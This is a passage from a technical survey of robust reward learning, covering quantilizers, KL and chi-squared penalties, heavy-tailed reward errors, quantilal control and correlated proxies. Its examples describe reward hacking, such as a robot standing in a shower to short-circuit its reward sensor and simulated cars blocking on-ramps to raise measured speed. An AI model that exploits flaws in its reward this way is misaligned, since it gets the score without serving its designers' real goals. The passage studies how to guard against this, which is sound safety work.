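*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) addresses the narrower question of how much better one given policy is than another under the unknown true reward. Its algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates this difference and leaves the choice of policy to the designer. It can use nearly optimal demonstrations as well as a person's preferences between pairs of runs or policies, and each piece of feedback rules out some rewards. Rob-ReL finds the largest difference $M$ and the smallest difference $m$ that the remaining rewards allow,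 and returns the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$. The error is then at most $(M-m)/2$, and any other estimate could be further off.

In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the policies, and how the world responds to them, from samples. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, estimating them from samples adds at most a chosen amount to the worst-case error. The number of samples required grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies all the feedback constraints with some slack.

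In one example, a person called Alice is on a three-lane road and values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. Rob-ReL had to compare always steering right with always steering left. It had six pieces of feedback from Alice but didn't have access to these values. The true difference was 0.39 in favor of steering right. The feedback was consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could have been off by up to 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been off by up to 1.64.

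But the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't determine which policy Alice preferred. A cautious designer might switch to a new policy only if $m$ is positive. Here, that rule would have blocked a switch from left to right that Alice would have liked.

### When the model of the teacher is wrong

PAGAR needs only a tolerance $\varepsilon$, but many methods assume an exact formula for how a person's behavior depends on the reward. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's long-run value and $\beta$ controls how reliably the person picks better actions. Real people don't follow such a formula exactly, so it matters how much a small error in the formula can distort the inferred reward.

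*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the distortion can be very large in tasks with continuous actions. For any model of the teacher and any set of demonstrations, it constructs a teacher whose KL divergence from the model is arbitrarily small in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this teacher was most likely to take, so the result doesn't rely on unlikely demonstrations.

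The construction changes the teacher's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. Like the exact steering angle, each of these actions has zero probability, so the changes barely affect the teacher's behavior. But these actions are the only points the algorithm observes.

Hong and colleagues consider such a teacher unlikely in practice. They rule it out with a condition called strong log-concavity. If the reward depends on a list of parameters $\theta$, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downward in $\theta$ by at least a fixed amount $c$. Intuitively, if raising a parameter has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make that action more likely again. Under this condition, the error has a linear bound:

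$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameters. The expectation on the right is the divergence between the real teacher $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations the teacher visits. The bound is proportional to this average divergence.

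A linear bound can still be too loose to use. If the teacher misjudges how the world responds to actions, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to the size of that misjudgment multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each step relative to the one before. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this multiplier is 1,000.

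Their experiments were more encouraging. In one, ten people steered a simulated spacecraft toward a landing pad, and the algorithm had to infer the pad's position from their behavior. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The algorithm made smaller errors as the researchers changed its model of the players from a nearly perfect pilot to one that behaved as they did. But each experiment had only one unknown number, so the results are weak evidence about rewards with many unknown parts.

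Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper works out which errors in the model are harmless. An algorithm that assumes a perfectly optimal teacher tolerates no errors. One that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies from any teacher who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, but it ranks all policies correctly only if the model has no error other than the value of $\beta$. All the standard models fail if the algorithm uses the wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the world responds to actions.

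Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can be about 0.5, which means that the two are almost unrelated.

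The reason is that some changes to a reward don't affect behavior. Suppose we add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. For a person with discount factor $\gamma$, the bonus for entering a state exactly cancels the penalty for leaving it on the next step. The person behaves the same way with or without the addition, so an algorithm that assumes $\gamma$ can't detect it, however large $\Phi$ is. If the real discount factor is $\gamma'$, the bonus and penalty don't fully cancel, and each arrival in a state $s$ adds $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s)$ to the reward. If $\gamma-\gamma' = 0.01$ and $\Phi(s) = 1{,}000$, the agent gets 10 extra points every time it enters $s$.

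Limiting the size of the hidden reward would help here, because it would also limit $\Phi$. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards, but warn that the set must still contain the true reward.

Hong and colleagues get their linear bound partly by assuming that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real problems. They also criticize the use of squared error, since a very small reward and its negative are close by that measure but rank policies in opposite orders. These objections are serious for anyone who wants a guarantee, but a worst case over all rewards doesn't predict the typical error, which was small in Hong and colleagues' experiments when the model was nearly right.

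For the Boltzmann model, Skalse and Abate also show that a teacher is safe to learn from exactly when the teacher behaves as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes this kind of teacher, such as a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, and finds that the learned reward carries over to new tasks about as well as the teacher does. A person who has the right goal but misjudges the effects of their actions may not behave as the model predicts for any similar reward.

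## Limiting rare large errors instead of the average error

A designer who limits only the teacher's average hidden loss has to allow for very large losses on rare actions, which is why a quantilizer spreads its choices so evenly. If the designer has reason to think that the teacher's rare mistakes are not that much worse than its common ones, the agent can favor the highest-scoring actions more strongly than a quantilizer does.

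### The Ball Theorem

One way to make large errors count for more is to raise them to a power before averaging. For any $p \ge 1$, the $L_p$ size of a hidden reward is

$$\|I\|_p \;=\; \big(\mathbb{E}_D\big[|I|^p\big]\big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p = 1$ this measure is the average absolute error, and for $p = 2$ it is the root-mean-square error. As $p$ grows, it approaches the largest error on any action the teacher takes. Hidden benefits now add to the total error instead of offsetting losses, so the adversary gains nothing from them. The case $p = 1$ therefore has the same solution as Taylor's problem, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $k$.

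Alex Appel's Ball Theorem (2023) gives the best strategy against every hidden reward whose size is at most $\varepsilon$. (These rewards form a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the stated reward.) The agent should take each action with a probability proportional to

$$D(a)\,\big((U(a)-v)^+\big)^{p-1}.$$

For $p = 1$ the exponent is zero, so the agent keeps the teacher's proportions among the actions that score above $v$, like a quantilizer. For $p = 2$ an action's weight is proportional to how far its score exceeds $v$. As $p$ rises, more of the probability goes to the highest-scoring action. At $p = \infty$ the agent optimizes, but only among actions that the teacher sometimes takes.

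The threshold $v$ again comes from the levelling argument. If the adversary commits first and lowers every high-scoring action to $v$, the lowest level it can afford solves

$$\big\|(U-v)^+\big\|_p \;=\; \varepsilon ,$$

and no strategy can guarantee more than $v$. To check that the agent can reach this limit, we need the guarantee of an arbitrary strategy $S$. By Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, it is

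$$\mathbb{E}_S[U] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\Big\|\frac{S}{D}\Big\|_{p'}, \qquad p' = \frac{p}{p-1}.$$

Let $Z = \mathbb{E}_D\big[((U-v)^+)^{p-1}\big]$, the constant that makes the agent's probabilities add up to 1. The agent's average stated reward exceeds $v$ by $\mathbb{E}_D[((U-v)^+)^p]/Z = \varepsilon^p/Z$. Since $(p-1)p' = p$, the density ratio has size $\varepsilon^{p-1}/Z$, and the worst expected loss is also $\varepsilon^p/Z$. Subtracting this loss from the average stated reward leaves a guarantee of exactly $v$.

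In the ten-action example with $p = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1.183$, $v = 7$. Only actions 8, 9 and 10 score above 7, by 1, 2 and 3 points. The squares of these margins add up to 14, which averages 1.4 over the ten actions, and the square root of 1.4 is 1.183. The agent takes action 10 half the time, action 9 a third of the time and action 8 a sixth of the time. Its stated reward averages 9.33, and the adversary can subtract at most 2.33, so the ramp guarantees 7. The best quantilizer under the same limit picks evenly between actions 9 and 10 and guarantees slightly less, 6.85.

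The table keeps $\varepsilon$ at 1.183 and varies $p$. The second column gives the largest hidden loss an action can have if the teacher takes it one time in a million.

| $p$ | Largest rare loss | Best strategy for the ten actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon$ | 6 to 10, equally often | 5.63 |
| 2 | $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$ | 10, 9 and 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 | 7 |
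| 4 | $32\,\varepsilon$ | 10 in 88 percent of cases, otherwise almost always 9 | 7.93 |
| ∞ | $\varepsilon$ | always 10 | 8.82 |

The higher guarantees come from stronger assumptions, so a designer can't get them just by choosing a larger $p$. The right $p$ depends on how concentrated the losses might be. Suppose the designer fears a loss of 5 on one of the ten actions, without knowing which. Its size is 0.5 for $p = 1$, 1.58 for $p = 2$ and 5 for $p = \infty$. With $\varepsilon$ set to these sizes, the guarantees are 7.33, 6.26 and 5, so the quantilizer ($p = 1$) is best. If the designer instead fears a loss of 0.5 on every action, the size is 0.5 for every $p$, and optimization ($p = \infty$) is best, with a guarantee of 9.5.

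*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) derives the same threshold equation and power rule for agents that make many decisions under uncertain rewards. It sums the errors over the actions instead of averaging them under $D$, so its formulas match the ones here when the teacher takes all $n$ actions equally often and $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by $n^{1/p}$. In the example with $p = 2$, its limit would be $\sqrt{14}$, or 3.74.

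None of these limits protects an agent that does things the teacher never does. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) makes this point about weighted $L_p$ limits in general.

### The KL penalty as an adversary

A similar calculation explains a penalty that developers often use when they fine-tune language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model while staying close to its original behavior. Here $U$ is the reward model's score, and the original language model takes the place of the teacher, so $D$ is its distribution over answers. The training objective is

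$$\max_S\;\; \mathbb{E}_S[U] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D),$$

where KL is the divergence that Cohen and colleagues used to measure closeness to an imitator, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Maximizing this objective is the same as planning for the worst hidden reward that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{-I/\beta}\big] \;\le\; 1 .$$

To see why, take any such $I$ and any strategy $S$ that stays within the teacher's repertoire. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

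$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}_S[I]}{\beta} - \mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\log\frac{D\,e^{-I/\beta}}{S}\right] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{-I/\beta}\big] \;\le\; 0 .$$

The expected hidden reward is therefore at least $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(S\,\|\,D)$. The adversary can reach this bound by setting $I(a) = -\beta\log\big(S(a)/D(a)\big)$, which penalizes actions that the agent takes more often than the teacher and rewards those it takes less often. The training objective thus equals the guarantee of $S$.

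The best strategy is a softmax, which multiplies the teacher's probabilities by an exponential of the score:

$$S(a) \;=\; \frac{D(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{U/\beta}\big]}, \qquad v \;=\; \beta\log\mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{U/\beta}\big].$$

Here $v$ is again the best guarantee. With $\beta = 2$, the agent in the ten-action example takes action 10 about 40 percent of the time and action 9 about 24 percent. It takes action 1 in 0.4 percent of cases, because a softmax gives every action a positive probability. The guarantee is 7.25, and in the worst case every action has a true reward of 7.25.

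Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a general version of this equivalence. If an agent maximizes reward minus any convex penalty, its policy is also optimal for some worst-case reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which hidden rewards the KL penalty and a wider family of penalties protect against. They credit Ortega and Lee (2014) with analyzing the KL case for single decisions.

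In one example, an agent crosses a small grid to collect a reward and loses points for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the goal, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the goal and raises the reward for moving toward the water, so the agent has no reason to prefer one move over another. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes but lowers the guarantee.

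Brekelmans and colleagues also relate the softmax to a wider family of power rules that includes the linear ramp. Members of this family approach the softmax as the power rises and the threshold falls at a matching rate, just as $(1 + x/n)^n$ approaches $e^x$ as $n$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while the power rises, the threshold can't fall far enough, and the limit is plain optimization instead.

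### What the KL penalty assumes about rare mistakes

By Jensen's inequality again, any hidden reward that meets the condition averages at least zero under $D$. Using the KL penalty therefore means assuming that the demonstrations are $k$-adequate with $k = 0$. To allow for an average loss of $k$, a designer can instead require that $I + k$ meet the condition. This lowers every guarantee by $k$ and leaves the best strategy unchanged.

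Hidden benefits have no ceiling, yet imitation isn't the only strategy with a guarantee, as it was when the hidden reward had no limits on either side. The reason is that benefits now offset very little. However good an action is, its term in the average can't fall below zero, so it frees at most $D(a)$ of the adversary's budget of 1. The same budget puts a tight limit on losses:

$$-I(a) \;\le\; \beta\log\frac{1}{D(a)} .$$

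If the teacher takes an action once in a million times, it can conceal a loss of at most $13.8\,\beta$.

More generally, the condition implies that losses of $x$ or more have a total probability of at most $e^{-x/\beta}$ under $D$. Losses above $10\,\beta$ may occur at most once in 22,000 runs, and losses above $20\,\beta$ at most once in 485 million. This is a strong assumption about anybody's mistakes. If one run in a million ends in a disaster that loses a million points, $\beta$ has to be at least about 72,000. With stated rewards between 1 and 10, an agent with a $\beta$ that large would do little except imitate.

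### Heavy-tailed errors

If hidden losses have a heavy tail under $D$, the true hidden reward is not among those the KL penalty protects against, however large $\beta$ is. A heavy tail means that the probability of a loss above $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$, which makes the average of $e^{-I/\beta}$ infinite for every $\beta$.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how training can go wrong in this case. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the stated reward as $U = V + X$, so their error $X$ is the hidden reward with its sign reversed. They prove that if the stated reward has a heavy tail under the original model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average stated reward while keeping an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

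The proof moves a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so the original model's error exceeds 1,000 once in a million answers. An agent whose error exceeds 1,000 once in a hundred answers gains about 20 points on average, with a divergence of 0.08 nats from the original. The original's error exceeds one million once in a trillion answers. An agent that raises this to once in 100,000 also gains about 20 points, but with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With an exponential tail, aiming for larger errors would not help, because gaining 20 points would always take a divergence of about 20 nats.

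These 20 points come entirely from errors. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the original has nearly the same true reward, so the agent scores extremely well with almost no real improvement. But if the hidden losses have a heavy tail, applying the same construction to them gives a policy with almost no divergence from the original and an enormous expected loss.

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will always produce such policies. When the objective subtracts a KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence may grow without limit, and the true reward may then grow too. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. A bounded reward function prevents the problem but can create another. Financial returns have heavy tails, so clipping a trading program's rewards would erase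 differences in size among its largest gains and losses.

Some of their results apply directly to quantilizers. Suppose an agent selects at random among outcomes whose stated reward exceeds a threshold, and the error is independent of the true reward. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true reward to what it was without a threshold. A quantilizer with a very small $q$ therefore gains no true reward on average, but its worst expected loss is still at most $k/q$.

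The tail of the loss distribution also determines which power rules a designer can justify. If the chance of a loss above $t$ falls in proportion to $1/t^a$, the loss has a finite $L_p$ size only for $p$ below $a$. With $a = 3$, the average squared loss is finite, so the designer can use the linear ramp. With $a = 2$, the average squared loss is infinite, but a quantilizer still has a guarantee because the average loss is finite.

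Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit if the true reward has no upper bound and the errors have light tails and are independent of it. Without independence, this can fail. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a mediocre outcome with a large error, so the average true reward stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because an outcome with a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score.

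One study examined two reward models to find out whether real ones have heavy tails. For the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The study also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

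This is good evidence that heavy tails weren't a practical problem for those models, but it concerns the scores, not the errors. Earlier experiments found that optimizing heavily against reward models makes answers worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies Rényi divergences as penalties for heavy-tailed rewards. This family includes KL as a limiting case, and its higher orders penalize large density ratios more severely. The paper's experiments use rewards with artificially heavy tails because common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. For KL penalties, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026)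 proves performance bounds when the reward model has bounded error in every situation and the noise has light tails. It leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

### Why a small average error is not enough

One objection to the KL penalty is that it leaves the reward model's errors in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, because the agent still maximizes the wrong reward, but over a smaller set of policies. The paper recommends improving the reward signal instead, and notes that some recent large-scale language model training has succeeded without a KL penalty.

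A better reward model helps, but a small average error on the training data doesn't ensure a good result. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model assigns 1 to an answer whose true reward is 0. If the original language model produces that answer once in 10,000 attempts and the reward model makes no other errors, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. An agent that maximizes the reward model's score may still give that answer every time.

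Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. They compare the agent with some better policy $S^*$ and define its coverage as

$$C \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim S^*}\!\left[\frac{S^*(a)}{D(a)}\right].$$

Coverage in this sense, $C$, is large when the original model rarely does what $S^*$ does. If $S^*$ always gives one answer that the original model gives once in 10,000 attempts, $C$ is 10,000. For any algorithm and any $C$ of at least 16 that is possible under $D$, there is a case where the agent falls short of $S^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 10{,}000$, this lower bound is a quarter of the reward scale.

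The linear ramp comes within a constant factor of this limit. Since $\varepsilon$ is the $L_2$ size of the hidden reward, the ramp's guarantee is at least as good as that of $S^*$, which is $\mathbb{E}_{S^*}[U] - \varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. The true reward of $S^*$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_{S^*}[U] + \varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, so the agent falls short of $S^*$ by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. The same ramp satisfies this bound for every $S^*$, and the designer needs to know only $\varepsilon$ to set its threshold.

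Huang and colleagues derive the ramp differently, by replacing the KL penalty with $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence, the same measure of departure from the teacher used in the correlation bound. In the ten-action example, $\beta = 0.6$ gives the ramp with $v = 7$. They prove a matching upper bound, up to a constant, when the designer chooses $\beta$ to suit $\varepsilon$ and $C$.

Their algorithm applies the penalty without retraining the language model. It works in three steps:

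1. Sample a batch of answers from the original model, score them, and use the scores to estimate the threshold.
2. Sample further answers, and accept each one with a probability proportional to its excess over the threshold.
3. Return the first accepted answer.

With the threshold at 7 in the ten-action example, the agent could accept action 10 every time it is sampled, action 9 two-thirds of the time and action 8 one-third of the time. It would need five samples on average. Extra samples bring the algorithm closer to the ramp but never make it greedier than that, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, becomes greedier as $n$ grows.

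Huang, Zhan and colleagues had already used a chi-squared penalty in training in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). They modify Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Their version replaces DPO's logarithm of the density ratio with a function that rises faster when the ratio is large. They prove that the amount of preference data their version needs depends on how well the data covers the policy to be matched. Methods without similar safeguards generally need data that covers every policy the agent might choose.

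With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a KL penalty can let the agent give a rare answer up to about 22,000 times as often as the original model, while the chi-squared penalty limits this ratio to about 10. Huang and colleagues report cases where the KL penalty can't achieve the ramp's guarantee for any choice of $\beta$.

The chi-squared guarantee still depends on knowing $\varepsilon$. True rewards in these papers lie between zero and a known maximum, so a designer can estimate the error by having people rate a sample of answers. If a single answer can do unlimited harm, the designer has to assume a value for $\varepsilon$, just as for $k$.

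## Decisions made in sequence

An agent that drives a car or writes a program makes many choices in a row, and each one affects what it faces next. The guarantees for quantilizers still hold if a complete policy counts as a single action, but few designers could list and rank complete policies. It is much easier to let the agent quantilize each choice separately, sampling from the top fraction of what the teacher would do at that point. However, the agent's small departures from the teacher then multiply from one choice to the next.

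### How density ratios multiply

At each step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes any given action at most ten times as often as the teacher does. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so over ten steps the quantilizer may follow some sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as often as the teacher does.

Suppose a trading program decides ten times whether to borrow more money. The teacher borrows more one time in ten, whatever happened before, so it reaches the maximum debt in one run in ten billion. The program quantilizes each decision separately with $q = 0.1$. If borrowing more always has the higher stated reward, the program does so at every step and always reaches the maximum debt. Suppose also that the only hidden loss is from a market crash at the maximum debt. With $k = 0.5$, the loss from the crash can be as large as five billion, and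 the program causes the crash in every run. A quantilizer that ranked complete runs, also with $q = 0.1$, would cause it in at most one run in a billion, for an expected loss of at most 5.

If the hidden losses add up across steps and no choice affects later steps, the agent's expected total loss is still at most $1/q$ times the teacher's, because the same bound holds at each step. In this case, which Taylor studied, quantilizing each step is both easier and better than quantilizing complete runs. Over ten repetitions of the ten-action example, the teacher's total stated reward averages 55. Sampling from the top tenth of complete runs raises this average to about 71, while quantilizing each step with $q = 0.1$ raises it to 100. With either method, the agent's expected loss is at most ten times the teacher's.

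The trading program fails the second condition because each loan makes the next level of debt reachable. To limit the program's losses, a designer has to compare how often the program and the teacher end up in each situation, as well as how they act there.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy worked out how to do this in 2018 for finite Markov decision processes. These are tasks with a finite number of states, where the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state $s$ has a known stated reward $U(s)$ and a hidden loss $L(s) \ge 0$. A reference policy replaces the teacher, and its average hidden loss is at most $k$.

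Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)$ be the same share for the reference policy. The guarantee of $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[U] \;-\; k\,\max_s \frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)} .$$

This is the formula for a single decision, with shares of time in place of probabilities. For the trading program, the ratio is highest at the maximum debt, where it is ten billion, even though no single step has a ratio above ten.

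Kosoy calls a policy with the best guarantee quantilal. For a single decision, such a policy samples from the top fraction of the teacher's actions. With many steps there is no such simple description, because the agent can't divide its time among the states freely. It has to begin at the starting state and may have to cross low-scoring states to reach a high-scoring one. Unlike an optimal policy, which can be best from every starting state, a quantilal policy depends on where the task begins, because the starting state affects the share of time spent in each state.

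With ordinary discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, just as some optimal policy does. Unlike the optimal policy, it may have to randomize.

Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds an exact quantilal policy. It solves a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the guarantee $v$ and, for each state and action, the share of time $x(s,a)$ that the agent spends taking that action in that state. The program maximizes $v$ subject to these conditions:

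- No share is negative, and the share is zero in any state that the reference policy never visits.
- The time spent in each state matches the arrivals there. If $p_0$ gives the starting probabilities, $T$ the transition probabilities and $\gamma$ the discount factor, then for every state $s'$
$$\sum_a x(s',a) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s'\,|\,s,a)\,x(s,a).$$
- For every state $s$ that the reference policy visits,
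$$v \;\le\; \sum_{t,b} x(t,b)\,U(t) \;-\; k\,\frac{\sum_a x(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s)} .$$

The last condition appears once for each state where the adversary could put the loss. In state $s$, the resulting policy takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing over many steps is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

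The method assumes that the hidden loss depends only on the current state. Leaving the stove on does harm mainly if the robot then leaves the house, so the state would have to include whether the stove is on. A designer who doesn't know what they have forgotten would have to include nearly every detail, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of details. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities. Kosoy left learning them to later work.

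### Quantilizing without a teacher

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* had applied quantilization to states a year earlier, without a teacher. Its agent observes a reward that is correct except in certain corrupt states. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves that no agent can do well if any state's reward may be corrupted in any way. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every true reward function there is an opposite one, in which a state worth 0.9 is worth 0.1, and corruption can make the two look identical to the agent. The agent then behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

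The positive result assumes that at most $m$ of the $N$ states are corrupt and that the agent can reach every state and stay there. It also assumes that high rewards are common, meaning that for any level $\delta$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states have a true reward of $\delta$ or more. The agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a random state from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, goes to it and stays there. In effect, it quantilizes with a teacher who chooses evenly among all the states.

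At least $(1-\delta)N$ states qualify, and at most $m$ of them are corrupt and worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, and with it the agent falls short of the best possible reward by at most

$$1 - \left(1-\sqrt{m/N}\right)^2$$

per step in the long run. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the shortfall is at most 0.06. If one in a hundred is corrupt, it is at most 0.19. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly everything.

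The agent has to randomize over the states it ends up in, not just over its actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to the same corrupt state, which looks slightly better. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes acts at random will spend almost all its time in the corrupt state. The quantilizer picks each state half the time. Sampling among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state.

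For tasks where the agent can't earn reward by staying put, the paper proposes sampling among policies that get their observed reward from separate sets of states. The resulting bound is often weak, because an agent that travels a lot spends little time in any one rewarding state. The paper calls this version impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every policy first.

The simpler agent, the quantilizer, did well in some small experiments. On a grid of 25 tiles, one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and up to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. After a million steps with four goal tiles, an ordinary reinforcement learner averaged a true reward of 0.01, while the quantilizer with $\delta = 0.8$ averaged 0.77. With two goal tiles, the quantilizer averaged 0.50. With one, it averaged only 0.05, although choosing equally often between the goal and the corrupt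 tile should have given about 0.45.

Visiting every state first is harmless on a grid, but in a task where a single visit to the wrong state does serious damage, it would cause the harm the method is meant to prevent. An agent with a reference policy does not need this exploration.

### A proxy that correlates with the true reward

In many tasks the stated reward is somewhat wrong everywhere, so counting corrupt states is not very useful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes the correlation constraint that Liu and colleagues later adopted. Its authors, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, argue that designers choose a reward with some typical behavior in mind. For example, someone who wants to shorten commutes might reward a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally.

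Let $\hat U$ and $\hat V$ be the stated and the true reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The stated reward is an $r$-correlated proxy if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat U\,\hat V\big] \;=\; r \;>\; 0 ,$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is now the reference policy's occupancy measure, its share of discounted time in each state-action pair. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This definition excludes agents that are merely mediocre, and it excludes stated rewards that had nothing to do with the goal in the first place. In the traffic example, cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, which was far worse than ordinary human driving.

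For any policy that stays within the reference policy's range of behavior, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac1r\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat U] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

standard deviations. The proof looks at $\hat U - r\hat V$, which has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move its average by at most the square-root term. That average is the gain in stated reward minus $r$ times the gain in true reward, and rearranging gives the bound.

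The bound suggests training the agent to maximize its stated reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard deviation of the stated reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call this method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. Computing the chi-squared divergence directly is infeasible in a large task, so ORPO trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output is used to estimate the density ratio.

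The usual penalty in RLHF compares the trained policy's choices in each state with the reference policy's, but not how often each policy reaches that state. Suppose that at each step the reference policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering a state it can never leave, and the trained policy has a 1 in 100 chance. Their choices differ by only 0.036 nats of KL divergence per step. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy spends 1 percent of its discounted time in the trap and the trained policy spends 50 percent.

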